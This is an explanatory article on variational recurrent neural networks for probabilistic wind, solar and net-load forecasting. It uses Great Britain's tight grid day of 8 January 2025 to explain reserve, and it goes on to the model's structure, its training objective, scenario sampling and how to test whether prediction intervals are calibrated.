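# Variational recurrent networks for wind, solar and net-load forecasting: are their uncertainty estimates calibrated, and can they guide reserve and balancing decisions?

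## What decisions do wind and solar forecasts feed, and why is one number not enough?

A variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) is a machine-learning model that processes a series of measurements in order and gives a probability distribution for future values. Researchers have built such models to forecast wind power, solar power and net load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. The main user of these forecasts is the system operator, the organisation that balances supply and demand on a grid from moment to moment. Because forecasts miss and power plants break down, an operator pays for reserve, which is capacity kept ready to raise or lower supply at short notice. The amount of reserve it needs depends on how wrong the forecast might be, which a single-number forecast does not show.

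Great Britain had a difficult day of this kind on 8 January 2025. At 20:30 on 7 January, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) warned the market that it expected to be 1,700 MW short of the spare capacity it wanted for the next evening's peak. According to NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2025), forecasters cut expected wind output by 800 MW and by a further 200 MW before that peak, and raised expected demand by 300 MW. The Medway power station also went offline for a time, removing another 340 MW.

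On 8 January 2025, the cash-out price peaked at £2,900 per megawatt-hour in six half-hours between 15:00 and 19:00, according to NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2025). This is the price at which companies settle the gap between the energy they contracted for and the energy they actually produced or used. NESO's *January 2025 Incentives Report* (2025) gives an average day-ahead wholesale price of £127 per megawatt-hour for the month. It also puts the cost of balancing the system on 8 January at £21.6 million, the highest of any day that month.

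Somers (2026) writes in *The Cost of Coverage* that a shortfall in forecast wind "helped push prices" to their peak. That wording seems about right, because NESO lists cold weather and high demand first and low wind as a further contributor. However, the two cuts to the wind forecast were together the largest setback on NESO's timeline. Nobody lost power. The 1,700 MW was a gap in the margin above demand, and NESO still counted 4,171 MW of unused capacity in the tightest half-hour.

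### Why supply has to match demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so any gap between supply and demand changes the frequency of the alternating current within seconds. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the spinning generators slow down, and rises in the opposite case. NESO's *What is frequency?* gives the British target as 50 Hz, with a required tolerance of 0.5 Hz either way and a tighter working limit of 0.2 Hz.

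If a large plant fails, automatic services called "response" stop the fall in frequency. The operator then calls on reserve to replace the missing energy and free the automatic services for the next fault. On 8 January the largest single source of supply was the North Sea Link cable from Norway, at 1,424 MW, and NESO had to be able to cope with losing it without warning.

Wind and solar complicate demand as well as supply. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that the control room cannot see the output of small wind and solar sites on local networks. The control room therefore has to forecast it. When that output drops, the national grid has to supply the difference, which the control room sees as a rise in demand. Weak wind in early January 2025 therefore cut the output of the large wind farms and also raised the demand that other sources had to meet.

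Net load captures this, though definitions vary. In *VRN3P*, a US project that built a VRNN to forecast it, Kundu, Campbell and colleagues (2026) define net load as demand minus the solar power generated on customers' own premises. They argue for forecasting that difference directly. The usual practice is to forecast demand and solar separately and subtract, which discards the links between them. For example, sunshine and temperature affect both solar output and air conditioner use.

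### A day of decisions

The day before delivery, power stations, wind farms and suppliers trade using weather forecasts, and plant owners or the grid operator decide whether to run slow plants. Engineers call the decision to start a plant "commitment", and it comes early because a cold gas plant can take hours to warm up. In Great Britain the owners mostly decide for themselves and send their schedules to NESO, which then buys changes, while in much of the United States the operator decides. *Recent developments in multivariate wind and solar power forecasting* (Sørensen, Nystrup and colleagues) puts the forecasts needed for the Nordic power exchange at 12 to 36 hours ahead, and those for managing fast reserve at no more than a few hours.

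NESO also buys part of its reserve the day before. One product, Balancing Reserve, has a daily auction covering each of the next day's 48 half-hours, with separate volumes for raising and lowering supply. According to NESO's *Balancing Reserve Auction Requirement Forecast*, the operator starts with a rough medium-term estimate of the volume and refines it using the latest wind and solar forecasts. If those forecasts are poor, NESO buys the wrong amount.

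The operator revises its plan as new weather forecasts arrive before delivery. It can tell cold plants to warm up, trade with neighbouring countries or pay customers to use less. On 8 January NESO gained 700 MW over the Viking Link cable from Denmark and 180 MW from customers who agreed to cut their use. NESO also holds contingency reserve against plant failures and forecast changes. The requirement for this reserve falls to zero by four hours before delivery, when less can still go wrong. Current±'s *NESO Electricity Margin Notice issued amidst limited options* reported a contingency requirement of 900 MW for that evening's peak.

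Companies' schedules become final one hour before each half-hour begins. NESO then corrects the remaining gap between supply and demand, mainly through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Generators submit offers (prices for producing more) and bids (prices for producing less), and the control room accepts whichever it needs. It issues about 3,100 such instructions a day, according to NESO's *What is the Balancing Mechanism?* From here on, "balancing" means all actions that correct this gap close to delivery.

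The final plan for the peak on 8 January was made at 15:24, about two hours ahead. NESO's *Request for Information* (2025) lists forecast demand of 45,576 MW at 17:20, operating reserve of 2,205 MW, and a surplus of 136 MW beyond that. NESO withdrew its warning at 16:15. The surplus was about 0.3% of forecast demand, so an ordinary forecast error would have used it up, along with some of the reserve.

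### Too little reserve, and too much

Upward reserve is the ability to add supply or cut demand, which the operator uses when the wind drops or a plant trips. Downward reserve is the ability to cut supply or add demand, which matters on a bright, windy holiday when few factories are running. In British winters the main concern is upward reserve, but downward margin became a concern in summer 2020, when demand fell to record lows, according to NESO's *What are margins?*.

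If the operator holds too little upward reserve, it must buy more from whichever providers are still available, at the price they ask. If those providers run out, NESO can take further steps, starting with recalling network equipment from maintenance and ending with disconnecting customers in rotation. If the operator holds too little downward reserve, the frequency rises and it must quickly find generators to switch off.

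Holding too much reserve also costs money, though less visibly. According to NESO's *Balancing Reserve*, providers of Balancing Reserve receive one payment for being available and another for any energy they deliver, so unused capacity still costs money every half-hour. There are also indirect costs, because a gas plant can offer to turn down only if it is already running, which burns fuel and may displace wind power that would have cost almost nothing. Consumers ultimately pay these costs. Kundu and colleagues cite an analysis by the Texas operator, ERCOT, which estimated that errors in net-load forecasts raise the average monthly requirement for one slower type of reserve by around 5 to 40%.

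Reserve is the operator's insurance against forecast errors, so the sensible amount depends on how likely large errors are. The average error is a poor guide to that. In January 2025, NESO's day-ahead demand forecast missed by 735 MW on average, but NESO also reports misses of more than 1,000 MW in 29% of half-hours and more than 2,500 MW in 1%, with a worst miss of 4,100 MW. Reserve equal to the average error would have fallen short repeatedly.

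### Point forecasts, intervals and scenarios

Suppose a wind farm can produce at most 12 MW. That is about the capacity of Kelmarsh, a six-turbine farm in the English Midlands whose records Somers used to test forecasts. A weather front should bring stronger wind tomorrow evening, but nobody is sure when. The numbers below are invented.

| Hour starting | Point forecast (MW) | 5% quantile (MW) | 95% quantile (MW) | Scenario A: front early (MW) | Scenario B: front late (MW) |
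|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 17:00 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 18:00 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| 19:00 | 9 | 5 | 11.5 | 10 | 9 |

A point forecast is one number for each hour, usually the average of what might happen. If the farm sells 6 MW for the hour from 17:00 and produces 3 MW, it falls 1.5 MWh short in each half-hour. That energy is worth about £190 at January's average wholesale price, but costs £4,350 at £2,900 per megawatt-hour. The farm cannot tell from the 6 MW figure how likely the higher cost is.

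A quantile is a level that output should stay below with a given probability. A 5% quantile of 2 MW means that the forecaster sees a 5% chance of output below 2 MW. If the 95% quantile is 10 MW, the range from 2 to 10 MW is a 90% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between such stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

Putting the same margin on either side of every point forecast does not work for wind power, because output cannot go below zero or above the farm's capacity. If a 12 MW farm is forecast to produce 11 MW, actual output can be at most 1 MW higher but up to 11 MW lower, so the distribution is skewed towards lower output, as Sørensen and colleagues note. Near zero, it is skewed towards higher output. Turbines also shut down in very high wind to protect themselves, and NESO expected about 8 GW of capacity to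 do so at the height of Storm Éowyn on 24 January 2025. A farm near the shutdown threshold is likely to produce either full power or nothing, so a point forecast that averages the two gives an output that will hardly ever occur.

Intervals still treat each hour separately. A scenario, by contrast, is one sampled path of future power over all the hours of the forecast. Both scenarios in the table stay inside the 90% interval at every hour, but they place different demands on whoever has to cover the shortfall. In scenario B, the farm runs 2, 3 and then 4 MW below its point forecast in three consecutive hours. A 4 MWh battery could cover the last of those hours if it occurred alone, but over the whole scenario the battery would be empty before 18:00, just before the 4 MW shortfall.

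Sørensen and colleagues likewise argue that forecasting each hour separately is not enough for decisions about starting and stopping plants or using storage, because errors persist from one hour to the next. A probabilistic forecast may come as quantiles, intervals or a set of scenarios, and which of these is useful depends on the decision.

### Chance in the weather and ignorance in the model

The uncertainty in the table comes from the front, whose arrival time can't be determined from the weather forecast available the day before. Training the model on a thousand more days of records from the farm would not remove this uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric. The right way to handle it is to forecast a wide enough distribution.

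A forecast can also be uncertain because the model has learned too little. If its training data contain no spell of hard frost, it has no basis for predicting how ice on the blades will affect output. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data or a better model would reduce it. It is the more dangerous of the two kinds because a model may give a narrow interval in conditions that its training data did not cover.

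Both kinds appear in NESO's explanations of its worst days that month. NESO traced its largest daily wind error, on 6 January, to wrong wind speeds in the day-ahead weather forecast. It attributed the demand error on 7 January partly to local wind output and partly to its own machine-learning models, which temperature swings had made less accurate. The line between the two kinds is not fixed, because what counts as chance depends on the information the forecaster has. A better weather model would have got some of those wind speeds right.

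### Recurrent networks in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit past data. A recurrent network is a version for sequences. It takes in the data one time step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, that sums up what it has read so far. In the simplest form the update is

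h(t) = f( W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b )

where x(t) holds the new inputs, such as the latest wind speed and power output, h(t−1) is the hidden state from the step before, W, U and b are the weights, and f is a fixed curve that keeps the values within bounds. The same weights serve at every step. Two evenings with identical readings at 16:00 can still lead to different forecasts, because the wind had been rising for three hours on one and falling on the other, and the hidden state carries the trace of that. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose information from many steps back. A common variant, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, adds gates that control what the state keeps and what it drops.

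With standard training, such a network returns one number per hour, and always the same number for the same inputs. Kundu and colleagues describe an earlier LSTM that forecast solar power up to 60 minutes ahead with errors of about 20% and gave no measure of their spread. Engineers can instead train a recurrent network to output quantiles, which yields the middle columns of the table. The model needs a source of randomness that is correlated across hours to produce the last two columns, where the front arrives early on one path and late on the other.

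## How does a variational recurrent network attach uncertainty to a forecast?

An ordinary recurrent network can give a distribution for each hour. Engineers make it output a mean and a standard deviation, and train it so that the resulting bell curves fit past outcomes. Generating whole scenarios is harder, because the network updates its hidden state by a fixed rule and the only randomness is the noise around each hour's output. Chung, Kastner and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Recurrent Latent Variable Model for Sequential Data* that this works poorly for strongly structured series, because the network has to turn a small random change in one output into a large change in everything after it. This makes it hard to generate, for example, a scenario in which a weather front arrives three hours early.

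At each time step, a variational recurrent neural network (VRNN) draws a latent variable, an unobserved random quantity that represents what the inputs do not determine. The draw affects both the output at that step and the hidden state, so it can also affect later outputs.

### The four parts of the model

Let x(t) be the power output in hour t, h(t−1) the hidden state after the previous hour, and z(t) the latent variable, usually a short list of numbers. N(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ~ means "is a random draw from". The prior, decoder and encoder below are all small neural networks.

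The prior gives the latent values that are plausible from the history alone:

[μ₀, σ₀] = prior( h(t−1) ),  z(t) ~ N( μ₀, σ₀² )

The decoder turns a latent value into a distribution for power. Even with z(t) fixed, the power remains uncertain by σₓ:

[μₓ, σₓ] = decoder( z(t), h(t−1) ),  x(t) ~ N( μₓ, σₓ² )

The hidden state then takes in both the power and the latent value. This is the update of an ordinary recurrent network with one extra input:

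h(t) = f( x(t), z(t), h(t−1) )

The encoder has a job only when the hour's power is on record, as it is throughout training. It takes that power and works back to the latent values that could explain it:

[μ_q, σ_q] = encoder( x(t), h(t−1) ),  z(t) ~ N( μ_q, σ_q² )

In an invented example for the same 12 MW wind farm, z is a single number, and positive values correspond to an early front. For 16:00 the prior is N(0, 1²), and the decoder's mean is 5 + 3z MW with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. A draw of z = 1 gives a mean of 8 MW, and a draw of −1 gives 2 MW. The two draws also lead to different hidden states, so the prior for 17:00 might be N(0.9, 0.3²) on the first path and N(−0.9, 0.3²) on the second, which keeps the front early on the first and late on the second. In a real network the latent numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

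Chung and colleagues tested how much this link between successive latent values matters by removing it, so that the prior no longer depended on the history. They scored each model on speech and handwriting by the log-likelihood it gave to examples held back from training (higher is better). On recordings of a single English speaker, the full VRNN scored at least 9,223 and the version without the link at least 8,933. An ordinary recurrent network that also output a normal distribution scored 3,539. On handwriting, the link made hardly any difference, and an ordinary recurrent network whose output mixed 20 normal distributions did about as well as a VRNN with one. Chung and colleagues designed the VRNN for data with little noise relative to signal, such as audio. Hourly wind power may well be noisier, so the speech results are weak evidence for using a VRNN on a grid.

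### What training maximises

Training aims to make the recorded outputs as probable as possible under the model. Computing that probability exactly would require averaging over every latent path that could have produced the record. With eight latent numbers an hour, a one-day path has 192 numbers, and the average has no workable formula. Variational inference instead fits a simple distribution, here the encoder's, to approximate the distribution of latent paths given the record, which can't be computed exactly.

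Write x for the whole recorded series, z for a whole latent path, p for the model's probabilities, q for the encoder's, and E_q for an average over draws from the encoder. Yang (2022), in *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes*, derives the objective in full. Its core is one line:

log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x, z) / q(z | x) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(x, z) − log q(z | x) ]

The equality comes from multiplying and dividing by q. The inequality holds because the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. For example, 1 and 9 average 5, whose natural log is 1.61, but the logs of 1 and 9 average 1.10. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It is lower than log p(x) by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of latent paths given the record. Raising the bound therefore makes the record more probable,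 or brings the encoder's distribution closer to that true distribution, or both.

A VRNN builds its series hour by hour, so p(x, z) is a product with one decoder factor and one prior factor for each hour, and q(z | x) is a product with one encoder factor for each hour. Logs turn the products into sums. Pairing each hour's prior with its encoder gives the objective that Chung and colleagues use:

ELBO = E_q Σₜ { log p( x(t) | z(t), h(t−1) ) − KL[ q( z(t) | x(t), h(t−1) ) ‖ p( z(t) | h(t−1) ) ] }

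The log p term measures fit and trains the decoder to set its standard deviation, penalizing values that are too small or too large. For a normal decoder, it equals −log σₓ − (x − μₓ)² / (2σₓ²), apart from a constant. If the forecast typically misses by 40 MW, a stated standard deviation of 20 MW scores −5.0, one of 80 MW scores −4.5, and one of 40 MW gets the best possible score, −4.2.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior and is zero when the two match. If the prior is N(0, 1²) and the encoder gives N(1, 0.5²), the divergence is 0.82. Moving from the prior to this distribution improves the training objective only if it raises the fit term by more than 0.82, which means making the recorded power about 2.3 times as probable.

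The divergence penalty matters because the encoder receives the recorded power that the decoder has to predict. Without the penalty, the encoder could learn to copy that power into z(t), and the decoder could recover it with a very small σₓ. The model would fit the training data very closely, but its forecasts draw z(t) from the prior, which does not have that information. The penalty limits how much information the encoder can pass to the decoder, and it also pulls the prior towards the latent values that the encoder produces.

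Training requires the gradient of z with respect to μ_q and σ_q, which drawing z directly does not provide. Programs instead draw a standard normal number ε and set z = μ_q + σ_q·ε, so that z changes smoothly with μ_q and σ_q.

The encoder is also an approximation because it ignores later data. A drop in power at 18:00 is evidence about the weather at 17:00, but the encoder for 17:00 uses only data up to 17:00. Yang points out that this simplification lets the encoder share the forecaster's hidden state. Havtorn, Borgholt and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Generative Latent Variable Models for Speech*, contrast the VRNN with a related model that also uses later data, by running a second network backwards through the record. They also mention that a VRNN can learn to ignore its latent variable, which is one of several ways training can degrade the intervals.

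### From one latent draw to a day-ahead forecast

Tomorrow's power is not available to the encoder, so a forecast has to draw its latent values from the prior. Suppose an operator wants a half-hourly forecast, issued at noon, covering the 72 steps to the end of the next day.

1. Run the network over the recent record, with the encoder supplying the latent values, to bring the hidden state up to noon.
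2. Draw a latent value for the next half-hour from the prior.
3. Draw a power value from the decoder's distribution.
4. Put both draws into the hidden-state update, as if the power value were a meter reading.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the next day. The result is one scenario.
6. Return to the hidden state at noon and start again with fresh draws, perhaps 1,000 times.

Sorting the power values for each half-hour gives estimates of the quantiles. For the half-hour from 17:00, the 50th lowest of the 1,000 values estimates the 5% quantile and the 950th lowest estimates the 95% quantile. Estimates of the tail quantiles are less precise with fewer paths. *LatentTrack* (Haq, 2026) uses 100 draws to evaluate a set of weather forecasters. The fifth lowest of 100 draws could easily lie anywhere between the true 1% and 9% quantiles, while the 50th lowest of 1,000 should lie between about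 the 3.6% and 6.4% quantiles.

A quantile of total energy over several hours comes from adding up the energy within each path and then sorting the totals. Adding the 5% quantiles of three separate hours usually gives too low a figure for the 5% quantile of their total, because it assumes that the low values for all three hours occur on the same path.

Sorting the samples also works when the forecast distribution is not a bell curve. Each decoder output is a bell curve, but a mixture of many with different centres can have a different shape. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *External Data-Enhanced Meta-Representation for Adaptive Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, add a latent variable to their model for this reason, because the distribution of household demand can have several peaks or long tails. A decoder that uses a normal distribution can still produce samples below zero or above a farm's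 capacity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting using Augmented Recurrent Input for Dynamic Systems*, note that another distribution can be used instead.

*VAEneu* (Koochali, Tahaei and colleagues, 2024) also reaches longer horizons by feeding forecasts back into a model trained to forecast a single step. This loop has a weakness because the network trains on real readings but has to forecast from its own draws. Liu and colleagues try to narrow that gap by training on the average of the real reading and the model's draw. Their encoder also uses the previous step's output in place of the current one, so it can keep working at forecast time. Li and colleagues do much the same in their 2025 model. Both groups replace the learned prior with a fixed N(0, 1²) for each latent number, so the divergence only keeps the encoder's output near that distribution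 and no longer trains a separate prior to anticipate the encoder. These models are closely related to the VRNN of Chung and colleagues, but step 2 works differently in them.

*Variational Streaming Flow* (October 2026) describes a forecaster that draws one latent value at the start of each path and holds it to the horizon. Whatever that value represents, such as a weather front arriving early, therefore persists automatically along the path. A VRNN draws a new value at every step, so an early front stays early only if the hidden state has learned in training to carry that information forward.

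### Where weather forecasts enter

The original VRNN was built to model data such as handwriting and has no input for a weather forecast. Liu and colleagues add an input, u(t), for quantities known in advance. In their model of machines such as compressors, u(t) is a control signal. For a wind farm, it would hold the time of day and the forecast wind speed and direction at step t. In the notation above, the prior becomes prior( h(t−1), u(t) ) and the decoder becomes decoder( z(t), h(t−1), u(t) ). The encoder and the hidden-state update also take u(t) as an input. Each of the 72 steps then uses the weather forecast for its own half-hour.

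Unlike a control signal, a weather forecast is uncertain, so the training data should contain past forecasts, issued as far ahead as those the model will use, rather than the weather that followed. A model trained on measured wind speeds learns how much power varies at a given true wind speed. If it is then run on forecast wind speeds, its intervals will omit the error in the weather forecast, which is often the larger part of the total uncertainty.

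Weather services also publish ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes predicting wind speed by taking several latent draws for each ensemble member and pooling the results. Fifty members with 20 draws each would give 1,000 outcomes. If the latent variable has already learned the usual error of a single weather forecast, the spread between members adds some of that error a second time.

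Li and colleagues object to treating weather as just another input, because temperature and the day of the week change slowly compared with a household's demand and a network may learn to nearly ignore them. Their 2025 model uses a second network to adjust the forecasting network's weights according to the weather. *From Shared Demand Patterns to Local Uncertainty* (Li, Cheng and Weng, 2026) applies the same idea to 590 demand profiles of customers and local transformers. Its model multiplies each demand reading by a factor computed from weather and calendar data before the reading enters the recurrent network, and a gating network selects the data sources that matter at that moment.

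### Random states, random weights and compressed inputs

"Variational" describes how engineers fit a distribution, not what the distribution represents, and power researchers use the word for three rather different designs.

In a VRNN the random quantity is a state of the world at each hour, such as how far the front has moved. Bayes by Backprop makes the network's weights random instead. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, replace every weight w with a normal distribution that has its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of quantities to train. Training minimises

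KL[ q(w) ‖ p(w) ] − E_q[ log p(data | w) ]

where p(w) is a prior chosen in advance and q(w) is the fitted distribution. These are the same two terms as before with the signs reversed, but the divergence now concerns weights.

*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) extends the method to recurrent networks. The network uses the same weights at every step, so each path needs only one draw of the weights, and the objective includes the divergence once for the whole sequence. A VRNN draws a new latent variable at each step and adds a divergence term for each draw. Dropout, a related method that takes less computation, randomly switches off parts of the network. *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes a recurrent version in which the same parts stay off through all the time steps.

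Blundell and colleagues distinguish random hidden units, which express uncertainty about a particular observation, from random weights, which express uncertainty about which network is appropriate. These correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. With unlimited records from the wind farm, the spread of the weights should shrink towards zero, while the spread of the hidden units would remain.

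A VRNN has a single set of weights after training, so nothing in its design makes its intervals widen in conditions missing from the training data, such as a hard frost. Random weights can widen the intervals, because networks with different sampled weights may give similar forecasts on ordinary days but different ones on a frosty day. A model could combine the two approaches by drawing its weights once per forecast path and its latent values at every step.

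Haq compares the VRNN with Bayes by Backprop on forecasts of air temperature 36 hours ahead, using models of about 20,000 parameters each. In the one training run that the study reports in detail, the VRNN had a median negative log-likelihood of 3.39, where lower is better, and Bayes by Backprop had 8.24. However, the VRNN carried memory from one window of data to the next, and the Bayes by Backprop network did not. The result therefore favours the VRNN as a whole, but is little evidence that random states are better than random weights. Haq also labels the spread between decoder means "epistemic". That makes some sense for Haq's own model, in which the latent variable generates a predictor's weights, but in a VRNN the same spread may mostly reflect variability in the weather.

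The remaining design uses a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder without the recurrent part, for tasks other than forecasting the spread directly. One such task is generating scenarios, as in *Long-Term Hourly Scenario Generation for Correlated Wind and Solar Power* (2023). The model decodes random draws from its latent space into new hourly series that resemble the historical ones. These series cover the range of wind and solar conditions that can occur at a site over the years. That range is useful for planning, but it is much too broad for forecasting tomorrow if the model doesn't use tomorrow's weather forecast.

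An autoencoder can also compress many inputs into a few latent numbers before a recurrent network makes the forecast. These numbers only summarize the inputs, so the forecast's uncertainty has to come from somewhere else. The term "variational recurrent" has come to be used loosely, as in the US net-load project. Kundu and colleagues use it for a variational autoencoder combined with a recurrent network, but the project team's 2023 slides for the Department of Energy also call an earlier model, kPF-AE-LSTM, "a VRNN model". That model gets its distributions from a separate mathematical operator placed between the autoencoder and the recurrent layers (Sen, Chakraborty and Kundu, 2022). An operator therefore can't tell from the name alone what an interval covers, and it is better to ask what the model draws at random and how often.

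### Adding up the spread

Suppose a VRNN forecasts the output of a group of wind farms for the next hour. The decoder gives a standard deviation of 40 MW for every latent draw, while its mean varies across draws with a standard deviation of 30 MW. Haq gives the total variance as the average of the decoder variances plus the variance of the decoder means.

√( 40² + 30² ) = √2,500 = 50 MW

The combined standard deviation is less than 70 MW, the sum of the individual standard deviations, because independent errors partly cancel. If the decoder means follow a normal distribution, so does the total. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the 90% interval is the central forecast plus or minus 82 MW.

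If an engineer saves computing time by running the decoder once, with the latent variable fixed at its average, the decoder still gives a standard deviation of 40 MW, but the 90% interval shrinks to ±66 MW. If the true spread is 50 MW, that interval contains only about 81% of outcomes, and wind output falls below its lower end 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. Over a year of such hours, wind output would be unexpectedly low for about 820 hours, when the operator had planned for 440.

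The opposite shortcut is worse. It keeps the latent draws but skips step 3, saving the decoder's mean each time. The resulting scenarios look good, if rather smooth, but their standard deviation is only 30 MW. The nominal 90% interval is therefore ±49 MW and covers only about 68% of outcomes.

By the tenth hour of the forecast, the 30 MW would no longer reflect the effect of the latent variable alone, because the decoder means also differ between paths when the earlier power draws differ. The rule for the total still holds, but the split no longer shows the original source of the uncertainty.

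The factor of 1.645 is less dependable than the rule for variances because it assumes a normal distribution. Suppose the front is equally likely to come early or late, which moves the decoder's mean up or down by 30 MW, and the decoder's own standard deviation is 5 MW. The total standard deviation is about 30 MW, so the normal formula gives an interval of ±50 MW. Sorting the sampled values gives an interval of about ±36 MW, and hardly any of the values are near the middle.

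## How can one tell whether prediction intervals are calibrated?

Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one checks it by counting how often outcomes fall inside their intervals. A single outcome cannot show that an interval is wrong. *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (Pinson, Møller and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a 50% interval from 1 to 1.6 MW and an outcome of 0.9 MW. Half of all outcomes are expected to fall outside such intervals, and nobody can tell whether this one is among those expected misses.

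### Coverage and reliability diagrams

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If x(t) is the outcome at time t, and l(t) and u(t) are the lower and upper limits, then over N forecasts

coverage = (number of times t with l(t) ≤ x(t) ≤ u(t)) / N

Coverage alone doesn't show whether an interval's lower limit is right, which matters to an operator buying upward reserve. A 90% interval that contains 180 of 200 wind outcomes has the right coverage. But if 18 of the 20 misses are below the interval, output has fallen below the lower limit 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

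A reliability diagram checks each quantile separately. For a quantile q(t) with stated probability α, the observed frequency is

a(α) = (number of times t with x(t) < q(t)) / N

A reliability diagram plots a(α), the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast's α quantile, against α. A calibrated forecast should lie close to the diagonal. Pinson and colleagues show a wind power forecast whose 60% quantile had 59.1% of outcomes below it. They judge its reliability rather good because no quantile was off by as much as 2 percentage points. That standard is reasonable in the middle of the distribution, but at the 1% quantile an error of 2 points could mean that output falls below the quantile 3% of the time, three times as often as stated.

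Easy hours can also make intervals look better calibrated than they are. Suppose a solar forecast's 90% intervals cover only 80% of daytime outcomes. If half the hours are dark and the forecast correctly predicts zero for all of them, coverage over the whole day is 90%. Flanagan, Kasha and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts*, exclude night hours from their error measures because including them would make a model look more accurate than it is.

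### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks the whole distribution at once. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome:

p(t) = Fₜ( x(t) )

where Fₜ is the cumulative distribution forecast for time t. With sampled scenarios, this is a matter of counting. If the 12 MW wind farm produces 3 MW at 17:00, and 120 of its 1,000 scenarios were below 3 MW for that time, the PIT value is 0.12.

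If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Over 200 evenings, each of ten equal bins should hold about 20 values. If the two end bins hold 35 each, 70 outcomes fell outside the central 80% interval, so its coverage was only 65%. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains that a U-shaped histogram suggests distributions that are too narrow, a hump suggests ones that are too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

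Forecasts can produce a flat histogram and still be of little use. Gneiting and colleagues simulate outcomes drawn from N(μ, 1), where μ is itself drawn anew each time from a standard normal distribution. One forecaster knows μ and states N(μ, 1). Another ignores μ and always states N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of outcomes. Over 10,000 forecasts, the first forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the second's covered 90.7%, and both histograms were flat. A wind forecaster who followed the second approach would issue the same distribution of output every day, whatever the weather forecast. Those forecasts would be well calibrated over the years but would not help in deciding whether tomorrow needs more reserve than today.

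In a third case, adapted from Hamill, the forecaster picks at random from three faulty distributions: one too high, one too low and one too wide. The faults nearly cancel, so the histogram still looks flat and the 90% intervals cover 89.5% of outcomes, even though every forecast is wrong.

### As sharp as possible, subject to calibration

Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, whether or not they are right. A common measure is the average width of the intervals, u(t) − l(t). In the simulation, the 90% intervals had an average width of 3.29 for the forecaster who knew μ and 4.65 for the one who did not.

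Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Both properties are needed, because a forecast of zero width is perfectly sharp even when it is wrong, and always forecasting the long-run distribution gives perfect calibration without using current conditions. They conjectured that following this rule leads to the ideal forecast, but showed that a flat PIT histogram is too weak a condition to guarantee it. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves a related result under a stricter condition called autocalibration, which requires that whenever the forecaster states a particular distribution, the outcomes that follow have that distribution. Among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest has the lowest average loss.

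*A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) still describes the rule as a central objective of the field, though *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that not everyone thinks a separate sharpness criterion is needed. A demanding enough calibration test, such as one that checks windy days separately, would already detect a forecaster who ignores the weather.

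Gneiting and colleagues also applied their rule to 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The persistence forecast takes the latest wind speed and adds the spread of recent errors. The autoregressive forecast comes from a standard time-series model, and the regime-switching forecast also uses readings from two other weather masts.

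| Forecast | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The autoregressive model looks best on the 90% intervals, but its 50% intervals are too wide and its PIT histogram has a hump. The regime-switching model has slightly low coverage and much narrower intervals. The rule does not determine how much coverage an operator should give up for narrower intervals. The last column, explained next, combines coverage and width in one number.

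### CRPS and the interval score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, measures the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome x. It has two equivalent forms:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(y) − 1{y ≥ x} )² dy = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

where 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose three scenarios give 2, 5 and 8 MW and the outcome is 3 MW. The scenarios miss by 1, 2 and 5 MW, or 2.67 MW on average. The average gap between two draws, including draws of the same scenario, is also 2.67 MW. The CRPS is therefore 2.67 − 1.33 = 1.33 MW. A point forecast of 5 MW would score 2 MW, because for a single number the CRPS is just the absolute error.

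The interval score, or Winkler score, needs only the two limits. For an interval with stated coverage 1 − α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

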